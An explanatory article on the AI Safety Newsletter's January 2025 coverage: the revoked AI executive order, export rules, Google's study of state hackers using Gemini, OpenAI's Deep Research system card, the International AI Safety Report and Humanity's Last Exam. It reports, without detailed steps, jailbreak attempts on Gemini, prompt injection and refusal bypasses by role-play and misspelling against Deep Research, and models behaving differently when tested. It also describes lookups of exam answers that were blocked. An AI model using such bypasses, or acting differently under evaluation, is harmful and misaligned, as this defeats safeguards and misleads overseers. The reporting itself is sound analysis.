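# AI Safety Newsletter, January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, the revoked executive order and Stargate

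## The newsletter and its two issues on January 2025

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free email bulletin from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for readers without a technical background. It covers developments in artificial intelligence and their risks. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does safety research, supports other researchers in the field and argues for safety standards. It started the newsletter in April 2023 and reported more than 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year earlier (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

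The newsletter's only January 2025 issue was number 46, "The Transition", published on the 23rd. The previous issue came out on 19 December 2024, and issue 47, "Reasoning Models", followed on 6 February. Corin Katzke and Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, wrote issues 46 and 47. Much of January's biggest news broke just before issue 46 or in the two weeks between it and issue 47.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. They measure the total for a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights",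 anyone can download and run.

### Timeline, 20 January to 6 February 2025

| Date | Event | Where CAIS reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI risk | Issue 46, part of the lead story |
| 20 January | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model | Issue 46, one link and a benchmark score; issue 47, lead story |
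| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a data-centre venture | Issue 46, one paragraph |
| 23 January | CAIS and the data company Scale AI release Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level academic questions | Issue 46, second story |
| 23 January | Issue 46 appears | |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new executive order on AI | Issue 47, one link |
| 27 January | Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fall 17% | Issue 47, lead story |
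| 29 January | Google publishes its findings on state-backed hackers | Issue 47, second story |
| 29 January | The UK government publishes the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risk | Issue 47, one line |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model | Issue 47, lead story |
| 2 February | OpenAI launches Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports | Issue 47, lead story |
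| 6 February | Issue 47 appears | |

### Issue 46

CAIS also publishes each issue as an audio narration, and the running times are a fair measure of how much space each story got. The lead story takes up 4 minutes 22 seconds of Issue 46's 11 minutes 20 seconds, and most of it covers Biden's last weeks in office rather than Trump's first days.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Transition*, by Katzke and Hendrycks, began with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security had just issued to update US export controls, which determine which countries and companies may receive advanced chips or models. The rule sorted countries into US allies, a middle group of most other countries, and countries under an arms embargo. A company based in an allied country could deploy AI chips freely in other allied countries and, up to a limit, in the middle group.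 It could also deploy "controlled" models, those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, in either group, but could develop them only in allied countries. Companies from the middle group faced limits on chips and could not train or deploy controlled models. Nobody could put AI chips or controlled models in an embargoed country. None of these restrictions applied inside the United States.

Two Biden executive orders came next. One directed agencies to find at least three federal sites for large AI data centres by February 2025 and to announce the winning private proposals by June, so that the centres could be running by the end of 2027. The other set security requirements for companies that sell software to the government and backed AI tools for cyber defence.

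The newsletter mentioned Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order in one sentence of the introduction and another near the end, where Katzke and Hendrycks called it the new administration's most significant official action on AI so far. They did not explain what the order had required. The Center for AI Safety had told readers in November 2024 that Trump would probably repeal it immediately. The three sentences on Stargate included Elon Musk's claim that the venture did not have the money.

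The HLE story then took 3 minutes 25 seconds, and an advertisement for CAIS's online course, which uses a textbook by Hendrycks, took another 1 minute 18 seconds. Together, these two segments on CAIS's own products made up about 42% of the issue. Three of the four links under "Research and Opinion" also led to work by Hendrycks or other CAIS researchers. R1 appeared twice, in one line of the industry links comparing it to OpenAI's o1 model and in the HLE story as the top scorer. A subscriber who read only the main stories on 23 January therefore saw R1 mentioned only to show how hard CAIS's exam was.

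CAIS disclosed its part in HLE in the story's headline, but its political interests were less visible. In 2024 it launched an advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most advanced models for hazardous capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. CAIS also credited the Action Fund with winning $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests advanced models. The newsletter's publisher is therefore a participant in the regulatory debates it covers. This is no reason to doubt the newsletter's dates and figures, but it is a reason to read its policy arguments and choice of stories with the publisher's position in mind.

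### Issue 47

Two weeks later, R1 had moved from the newsletter's list of links to its lead story, which takes up 4 minutes 45 seconds of a nine-minute narration. Katzke and Hendrycks described R1, the fall in Nvidia's shares and OpenAI's two new releases. They then argued that compute still mattered for AI development and that export controls therefore mattered too.

One line among the government links mentioned the International AI Safety Report, but not its findings. The list also included the first measures of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February, and the departure of Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute. For Trump's new executive order, it quoted one sentence about American dominance in AI. The Center for AI Safety did not explain until issue 50 that the order gave the administration 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan".

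### State-backed hackers on Gemini

Issue 47's second story, just under two minutes long, summarised Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). The team, which tracks hackers who work for governments, matched the technical traces of hacking groups it already knew to activity on Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Human analysts and a language model then examined those groups' prompts. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the research covered 2024.

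Google found that government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for ordinary work such as fixing code, translating, reading up on publicly known software flaws and researching targets.

- Iranian groups were the heaviest users. More than ten of them appeared in the data, and one, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. It researched individual defence experts and drafted material for phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving up passwords or access. Iranian actors also made up three quarters of the use by propaganda operations, which Google counted separately.
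- Chinese groups asked how to move deeper into a network after breaking in, how to extract data and how to avoid detection. Google compared their questions to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine tasks.
- North Korean groups researched hosting providers and the South Korean military. They also drafted cover letters, which would fit the country's known efforts to place IT workers secretly in Western companies.
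- Russian groups used Gemini little, mainly to rewrite existing malware in another programming language or to add encryption to code.

Hackers made crude attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards. They pasted in "jailbreak" prompts from the internet (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training), added a request for malware, and gave up when Gemini refused. One group ended its session after Gemini refused to write a program to flood a website with traffic. Google concluded that AI was making these hackers faster without giving them new capabilities, and that it was "not yet the game-changer" some people described.

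That conclusion rests on partial evidence, because Google could study only groups it had already identified, and only what they typed into its own product. Light Russian use of Gemini could equally mean that these groups have little interest in AI or that they prefer another model. Refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, pointed out to TechTarget that hackers can get plenty of useful code without asking for anything openly malicious. One Chinese group, for instance, had Gemini write code to read Windows event logs, which is a normal administrative task.

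Katzke and Hendrycks reported the main finding correctly, though under the heading "State-Sponsored AI Cyberattacks", which suggests more than research help and cover letters. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) told readers that things were not as bad as some headlines implied. The Center for AI Safety also called Google's findings the first comprehensive evidence of how such hackers use AI. That claim depends on the word "comprehensive", because OpenAI had published its own findings on state-affiliated hackers in February 2024.

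They then added their own argument about open-weight models. Google can monitor Gemini accounts and close them, but a hacker who runs R1 on a private machine has no account to close, and DeepSeek has no log of the prompts. This seems right, and it also means nobody could repeat Google's study for models run this way. They left out a partial remedy that CAIS had been working on: safeguards that users cannot strip from an open-weight model by training it further. Issue 46's link list included a paper on that method.

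The reassuring part of Google's finding held for less than a year. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google has also announced the first case of an attacker holding a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw still unknown to the software's makers) that it believes the attacker developed with AI. In September 2026, Google described attackers handing more of their work to autonomous AI agents (Mitchell, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, 2026).

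### Deep Research and its missing system card

The sharpest criticism in issue 47, made in two sentences of the lead story, is that OpenAI launched Deep Research without a system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety tests and known risks. The Center for AI Safety wrote that this appeared to violate a voluntary commitment to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The complaint was more serious because Deep Research gave the public its first access to o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, although in an early version that OpenAI had adapted for browsing.

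Katzke and Hendrycks added that the model's results on OpenAI's safety evaluations were unknown. This was nearly true, because OpenAI had published a risk rating but no test results. A note of 3 February on its launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025), rated the model "Medium" risk, the highest level at which the company's rules allowed release. The note also promised a system card when OpenAI extended access from subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan to those on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) repeated the promise on 7 February, the day after issue 47.

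OpenAI kept to that schedule. Its *Deep research System Card* (2025) came out on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that Plus subscribers got access the same day. OpenAI's card rates the model "Medium" for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

It also contains details that Pro subscribers had not been given. Deep Research reads web pages that strangers control, so an attacker can plant instructions in a page that the model may obey. In OpenAI's tests on a version without the added protections, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time, and attacks involving images up to 18.5% of the time. With the protections, the highest rates were about 0.5% for text and 2.6% for images. Outside testers still got past some of the model's refusals with role-play,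 euphemisms and deliberate misspellings. OpenAI said it had done its main safety testing before the launch and used the weeks afterwards for further checks on selected risks.

The complaint that OpenAI broke its word was fair, at least as a complaint about lateness. The wording that CAIS quoted sets no deadline, and OpenAI treated the Pro launch as a limited release. But anyone in a supported country could buy a Pro subscription, so "limited" overstates the restriction. OpenAI had also released Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to US Pro users only in January, and it lists a system card for Operator from that same month. Nobody could enforce the commitment. Google faced similar criticism. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that critics saw a breach of promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July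 2023 and at an international summit.

### The newsletter in late 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, and has done so about every two weeks since July 2026. Issue 86, published on 24 November 2026, was credited to Laura Hiscott, Hendrycks and CAIS. It led with accusations of recklessness against the AI company Anthropic as the company went public, and also covered lawsuits over loss of control of AI and Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. Hacking has become a regular subject. Issue 80, on 1 September, led with AI's role in attacks on critical infrastructure, and issue 84, on 27 October, led with fears of a "hackpocalypse".

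## The revoked executive order and the International AI Safety Report

### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies. It affected AI companies mainly through section 4.2, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition in the Federal Register (2023) covers large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

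A developer cannot know before training whether a model will meet that description. The order therefore used compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

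A cluster of the minimum reportable size, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main training threshold of 10^26 operations. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could be dangerous in that field.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission for a training run or a release, or allow the government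 to stop one.

The executive order made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, responsible for the testing standards and gave it 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and safe development. The Energy Department had to build tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure every year.

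### What had taken effect by January 2025

The Commerce Department quickly sent AI developers a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), and by October companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counted more than a hundred completed actions across the government. The US AI Safety Institute had started testing models before release under agreements with two developers. The White House budget office had told agencies to adopt safeguards wherever their use of AI could affect people's rights or safety.

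In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system, under which companies would report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. A separate proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware. The Biden administration finalised neither proposal, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* pointed out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) described the reporting duty as in effect until the revocation. Both accounts are right, because the duty existed and Commerce had used it, but no regulation backed it when the order was revoked.

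### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, as the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That document's opening attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

Trump gave his reasons for the revocation three days later in Executive Order 14179, issued the day issue 46 appeared. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) attributes the revocation to this second order, although the order's text in the Federal Register (2025) already calls the 2023 order "revoked". The new order required officials to review all agency actions taken under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "dominance" in AI. It also commissioned the AI Action Plan and gave the budget office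 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. It replaced the 2023 order's policy but placed no duties on AI developers, so the earlier reporting requirement was not replaced.

Much of the order's work survived the revocation. Agencies had already published their reports and guidelines, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". The AI Safety Institute also survived, because the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST under the department's existing powers.

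In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's duties changed less than his complaint suggests. It would still test models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign models for back doors and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

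### The arguments over revocation

The administration argued that the 2023 order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and would stifle innovation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump, warned of hobbling American companies while China advanced. Trump's campaign platform also included a complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas", which was linked to a wider belief among his allies that chatbots had a liberal bias.

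There is little evidence that the order was a burden. The White House did not name any requirement that had delayed a product. Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI and a supporter of the new administration's approach, called the order too long but declined to name a harmful part, and he strongly agreed with some of it. The bias complaint has little to do with section 4.2, which did not regulate what chatbots could say.

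A better objection concerned the law behind the reports. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute meant to secure supplies for national defence. Some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the act. The Commerce Department replied in its proposed rule that weapons makers and cybersecurity companies were adopting AI, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The act lets a president demand information for studies of industry, but a report on whether a chatbot can copy itself is quite different from an inventory of steel or shells. A statute written for AI would have met this objection, and a new president could not have revoked it by executive order.

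Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, called the move a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". The government lost its only general power to make an unwilling developer share dangerous test results. The value of that power is hard to judge because the exchanges were confidential and the public knows little about how they worked. But the reporting requirement seems to have placed only a small burden on a handful of very large companies. On the available evidence, the case for keeping it was stronger than the case for ending it, even if its legal basis needed repair.

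### Biden's last three actions

The AI Diffusion Framework was the most ambitious of the three Biden measures in issue 46. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most powerful models, anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| | Allies | Middle group | Embargoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Most other countries | China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau |
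| Advanced chips | No licence for local companies that certify compliance | Small orders exempt; larger ones subject to national limits or security approval | Existing strict controls continue |
| Closed model weights, 10^26 operations or more | Available to local companies under security conditions | Refusal presumed for local companies | Refusal presumed |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* described this structure correctly, but its summary overstated the restrictions on models and slightly understated those on chips.

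Katzke and Hendrycks wrote that companies from the middle group could not train or deploy models above the threshold. The rule controlled where the weights went but placed no new restriction on using such a model over the internet, so a company in India or Brazil could still have built a product on one that ran in an American data centre. It also exempted open-weight models, however much compute had gone into them. The newsletter mentioned neither exception, though the second was important to its coverage because its next issue led with an open-weight model. For closed weights, "prohibited" is roughly accurate, since ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a presumption of denial outside the allied countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms the newsletter's point that companies from allied countries could keep such weights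 in the middle group if they met security standards.

The newsletter wrote that companies from allied countries could deploy chips "freely" in other allied countries. An American company using the rule's broadest authorisation had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. The allowance for approved companies from the middle group would grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The Bureau set this allowance to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

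Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Shortly before that, the Bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Trump at first left in place the infrastructure order, which opened federal land to AI data centres. Asked about it on 21 January, he said it "sounds to me like it's something that I would like". Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump had spared it because he wanted the industry to grow. In July 2025, Trump revoked it with an order that kept the aim of building on federal land but dropped Biden's clean-energy conditions. By then, the Energy Department had chosen four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

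The cybersecurity order remained the most intact. In June 2025 Trump amended it, removing the requirement that software suppliers submit proof of secure development to the government and narrowing the sections on AI, but he left much of the rest in place.

### Federal checks return in 2026

In June 2026, seventeen months after the revocation, the same administration issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model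 Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. That month the White House reached an accord with six companies.

The 2023 order was milder than this, since it only required companies to report. It was also more predictable, because any developer could tell from the thresholds whether it applied to them. In early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The complaint about "government control" over AI development fits the events of June 2026 better than it fits section 4.2.

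### The International AI Safety Report

On 29 January 2025, nine days after the revocation, the UK government published the first full *International AI Safety Report*. Governments had agreed to commission a shared review of the science at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the report. The full version had 96 contributing experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries (including the United States and China), the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

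Bengio and colleagues limited themselves to general-purpose AI and sorted its risks into three classes:

- **Malicious use** covers scams and fake sexual images, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
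- **Systemic risks** come from wide adoption. They include job losses, dependence on a few companies, environmental costs, and harm to privacy and copyright.

The International AI Safety Report had stronger evidence for some risks than for others. Scams and fake images made with AI were already causing documented harm. For biological weapons, the report had to rely on tests of what models could do. In one test, experts preferred a model's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with PhDs 72% of the time. A good plan is still far from a working weapon, and the report did not treat the two as equivalent. It also found that no existing training method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs.

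The experts disagreed most about loss of control. They broadly agreed that the models available at the time could not cause it. Some thought it implausible in the future, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. They also disagreed about the pace of progress, which they thought could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

The report recommends no policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may find that the harm has already happened. Making no recommendations helped keep countries with very different policies in one project, but it also let either side of the argument over the 2023 order quote the report. The report is most directly relevant to that argument because a government in this dilemma needs evidence,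 and the United States had just given up its power to demand some from developers.

The report was also soon out of date. It covered research only up to 5 December 2024, before R1 existed, though Bengio added a note on early results from OpenAI's o3 model. Two shorter updates followed in 2025 to fill such gaps. The October update attributed much of the recent progress to reasoning techniques and to extra compute used when models are run. It also reported that several developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The November update focused on safeguards and reported that they had improved, but that a skilled attacker given ten attempts could still get past them about half the time.

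The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India, with more than 100 contributing experts. Bengio and colleagues kept the three classes of risk and added that some models had learned to tell a test from real use and could behave differently in each, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, most of them voluntary. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not back this edition. TIME reported that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final text.

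## Humanity's Last Exam

### Why CAIS and Scale AI built it

By the end of 2024, the leading language models scored above 90% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark in dozens of academic subjects that Hendrycks and colleagues had published in 2021. With scores this high, the benchmark could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented a much harder replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which they meant to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Each question in a closed-ended benchmark has one short answer that a grader can check.

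One question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Another requires knowing how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. According to the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions in the final exam, biology and medicine for 11% and computer science for 10%. About 14% of questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions, with at least five options, make up 24% of the exam, and the rest require an exact answer. A second language model marks the answers, because a simple text comparison would reject "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5".

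### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

CAIS and Scale AI built the exam in five steps:

1. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions with an answer and a worked solution. The questions had to be original and hard to look up. The best 50 earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.
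2. Before any person reviewed a question, several leading models tried it. An exact-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question between one and three reviews and helped its author to improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained.
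4. Organisers and trained expert reviewers picked the final questions from those that the first round had rated good or outstanding.
5. The organisers published one set and kept another private. A model that has memorised the published answers should do noticeably worse on the private set.

The number of public questions then fell. Phan and colleagues counted 3,000 in January 2025, and issue 46 gave the number as "over 3,000". Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives 2,700 after the second review and a final total of 2,500 on 3 April 2025. It does not explain the difference between 3,000 and 2,700.

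The last cut came from two clean-ups. CAIS and Scale AI invited the public to report errors until 21 March and removed the questions that people had correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model got a question right with search but wrong without it, a person checked how easy the answer was to find. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. The exam had evidently included some searchable questions, although the aim was to exclude them and Issue 46 had described the questions as impossible to answer through a simple internet search.

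### The launch scores

| Model | Used in the screen? | Accuracy, January 2025 | Calibration error, January 2025 | Accuracy, final 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 3.3% | 92.5 | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.8% | 93.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% | 88.9 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 5.0% | 93.1 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.2% | 93.9 | – |
| o1 | Yes | 9.1% | 93.4 | 8.0% |
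| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 9.4% | 81.8 | 8.5% |

Issue 46 reported that R1 had the highest score, at 9.4%, but the way the questions were selected made the comparison unequal. Screening removed questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or o1 could answer, so those four models were bound to score low. Phan and colleagues attribute the few points they did get to randomness, since a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly the next time. R1 was not used in the screening, so questions it could answer were not removed on that basis.

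Screening only partly explains the low scores. Grok 2 was not used to screen the questions either, yet it scored only 3.8%, which suggests that the questions were hard for most models of that period.

R1 also cannot read images, so it took only the text questions. On those questions in the final set, R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. The margin of error on R1's score is 1.2 points either way, so "roughly level with o1" would have been a better summary than "leads". Phan and colleagues warned against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

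### Calibration error

The organisers also asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. Calibration error is the gap between that confidence and how often the model is right. The scoring code sorts the answers by stated confidence, splits them into groups of about 100, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

calibration error = √[ Σ (n / N) × (c − a)² ]

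For each group, n is the number of answers, c the average confidence and a the share of correct answers. N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 9 right. With only this one group of answers, the calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, or 81 points. If it also answers another 100 questions with 50% confidence and gets 10 right, the gap for that group is 40 points. The combined error is √[(81² + 40²) / 2], or about 64. This is higher than the plain average of 60.5 because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

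The first example is close to R1's real result, which was the best of the seven. The Center for AI Safety told readers that errors this large meant models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities. That is broadly right, but the exam exaggerates the problem. Its screening kept questions that models got wrong, including those they got wrong confidently, so the same models would probably look better calibrated on questions not selected this way.

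Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72, while the model just below it had 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34.

### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse used both human review and AI analysis, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

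The review process could miss such errors. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Issue 46 called the questions "rigorously validated" and did not mention this limit.

The screen kept questions that models failed, which raised the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one of those correctly was marked wrong. If, for illustration, 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed the screen and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The prizes also rewarded authors for questions that models failed, whatever the reason.

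Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. From their own audits, they estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer the figure was 25%, so part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from how many experts look at each question. Even their lower estimate puts hundreds of the 2,500 answers in doubt. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

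A larger check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Experts reviewed all 2,500 questions, and AI models attempted each one as a cross-check. The project passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts could not settle them. One faulty question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The answer is exactly 1 in theory, but the key gave a lower figure on the grounds that hardware introduces small rounding differences.

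Many of the 1,143 repairs corrected only the worked solution, which is not scored, so fewer than 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text questions before and after the repairs. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on questions with a repaired problem or answer, and by about 8 to 12 points on the whole text set. These gains imply that such questions make up roughly a quarter of the text set. That share is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the organisers', although some repairs fixed notation rather than substance.

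Wrong answers were not unusually common in chemistry and biology. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues found that 38.2% of those in biology and medicine had wrong answers, compared with 36.8% in mathematics, by far the exam's largest subject.

The true gain may be smaller than the reported one. Alibaba develops models that take the exam, and its reviewers rechecked questions on which strong models disagreed with the answer key. This method is more likely to catch errors that lowered models' scores than errors that happened to raise them, although experts made the final decisions.

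The errors distorted the scores, but no model in the comparison overtook another after the repairs. Calibration also improved, with GPT-5.2's error falling from 45 to 36, so some of the confidence that had looked excessive was justified.

### The 50% forecast

Phan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and issue 46 repeated this. Models without tools such as web search fell short of 50%. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard in August was GPT-5's 25.3%. On the text questions, Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, and 48.2% with their corrected answers. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different benchmark, reported that the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38% in early 2026.

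In July 2025, xAI claimed a score of 50.7% for its Grok 4 Heavy system with tools, though only on the text questions. The forecast therefore came true on its most generous reading but failed under the original test conditions, which used all the questions and no tools. It was still a good forecast, because the best score roughly quadrupled in a year and a model passed 50% without tools by April 2026. The main text in *Nature* no longer contains the prediction.

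Longer reasoning probably explains part of the rise. In the *Nature* paper's comparison of six reasoning models, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time output length doubled, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then fell. Models may write more when a question is too hard for them, so the fall does not prove that extra reasoning reduces accuracy.

### Scores in 2026

Companies and news reports often quote results from different versions of the test side by side. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* was a response to this confusion, because the official leaderboard leaves out tools and other rankings mix the full exam with the text-only one. The main results of 2026 separate as follows:

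- Without tools, Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% in April, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of Anthropic's model card. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.9% in September.
- With tools, Mythos Preview reached 64.7% and Fable 5.1 reached 65.0%. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists 70.0% on the full exam for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a figure from its developer, Moonshot.

Tools added about eight points for Mythos Preview but only four for Fable 5.1. Web access also lets a model look up the exam's questions and answers, which are public. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up.

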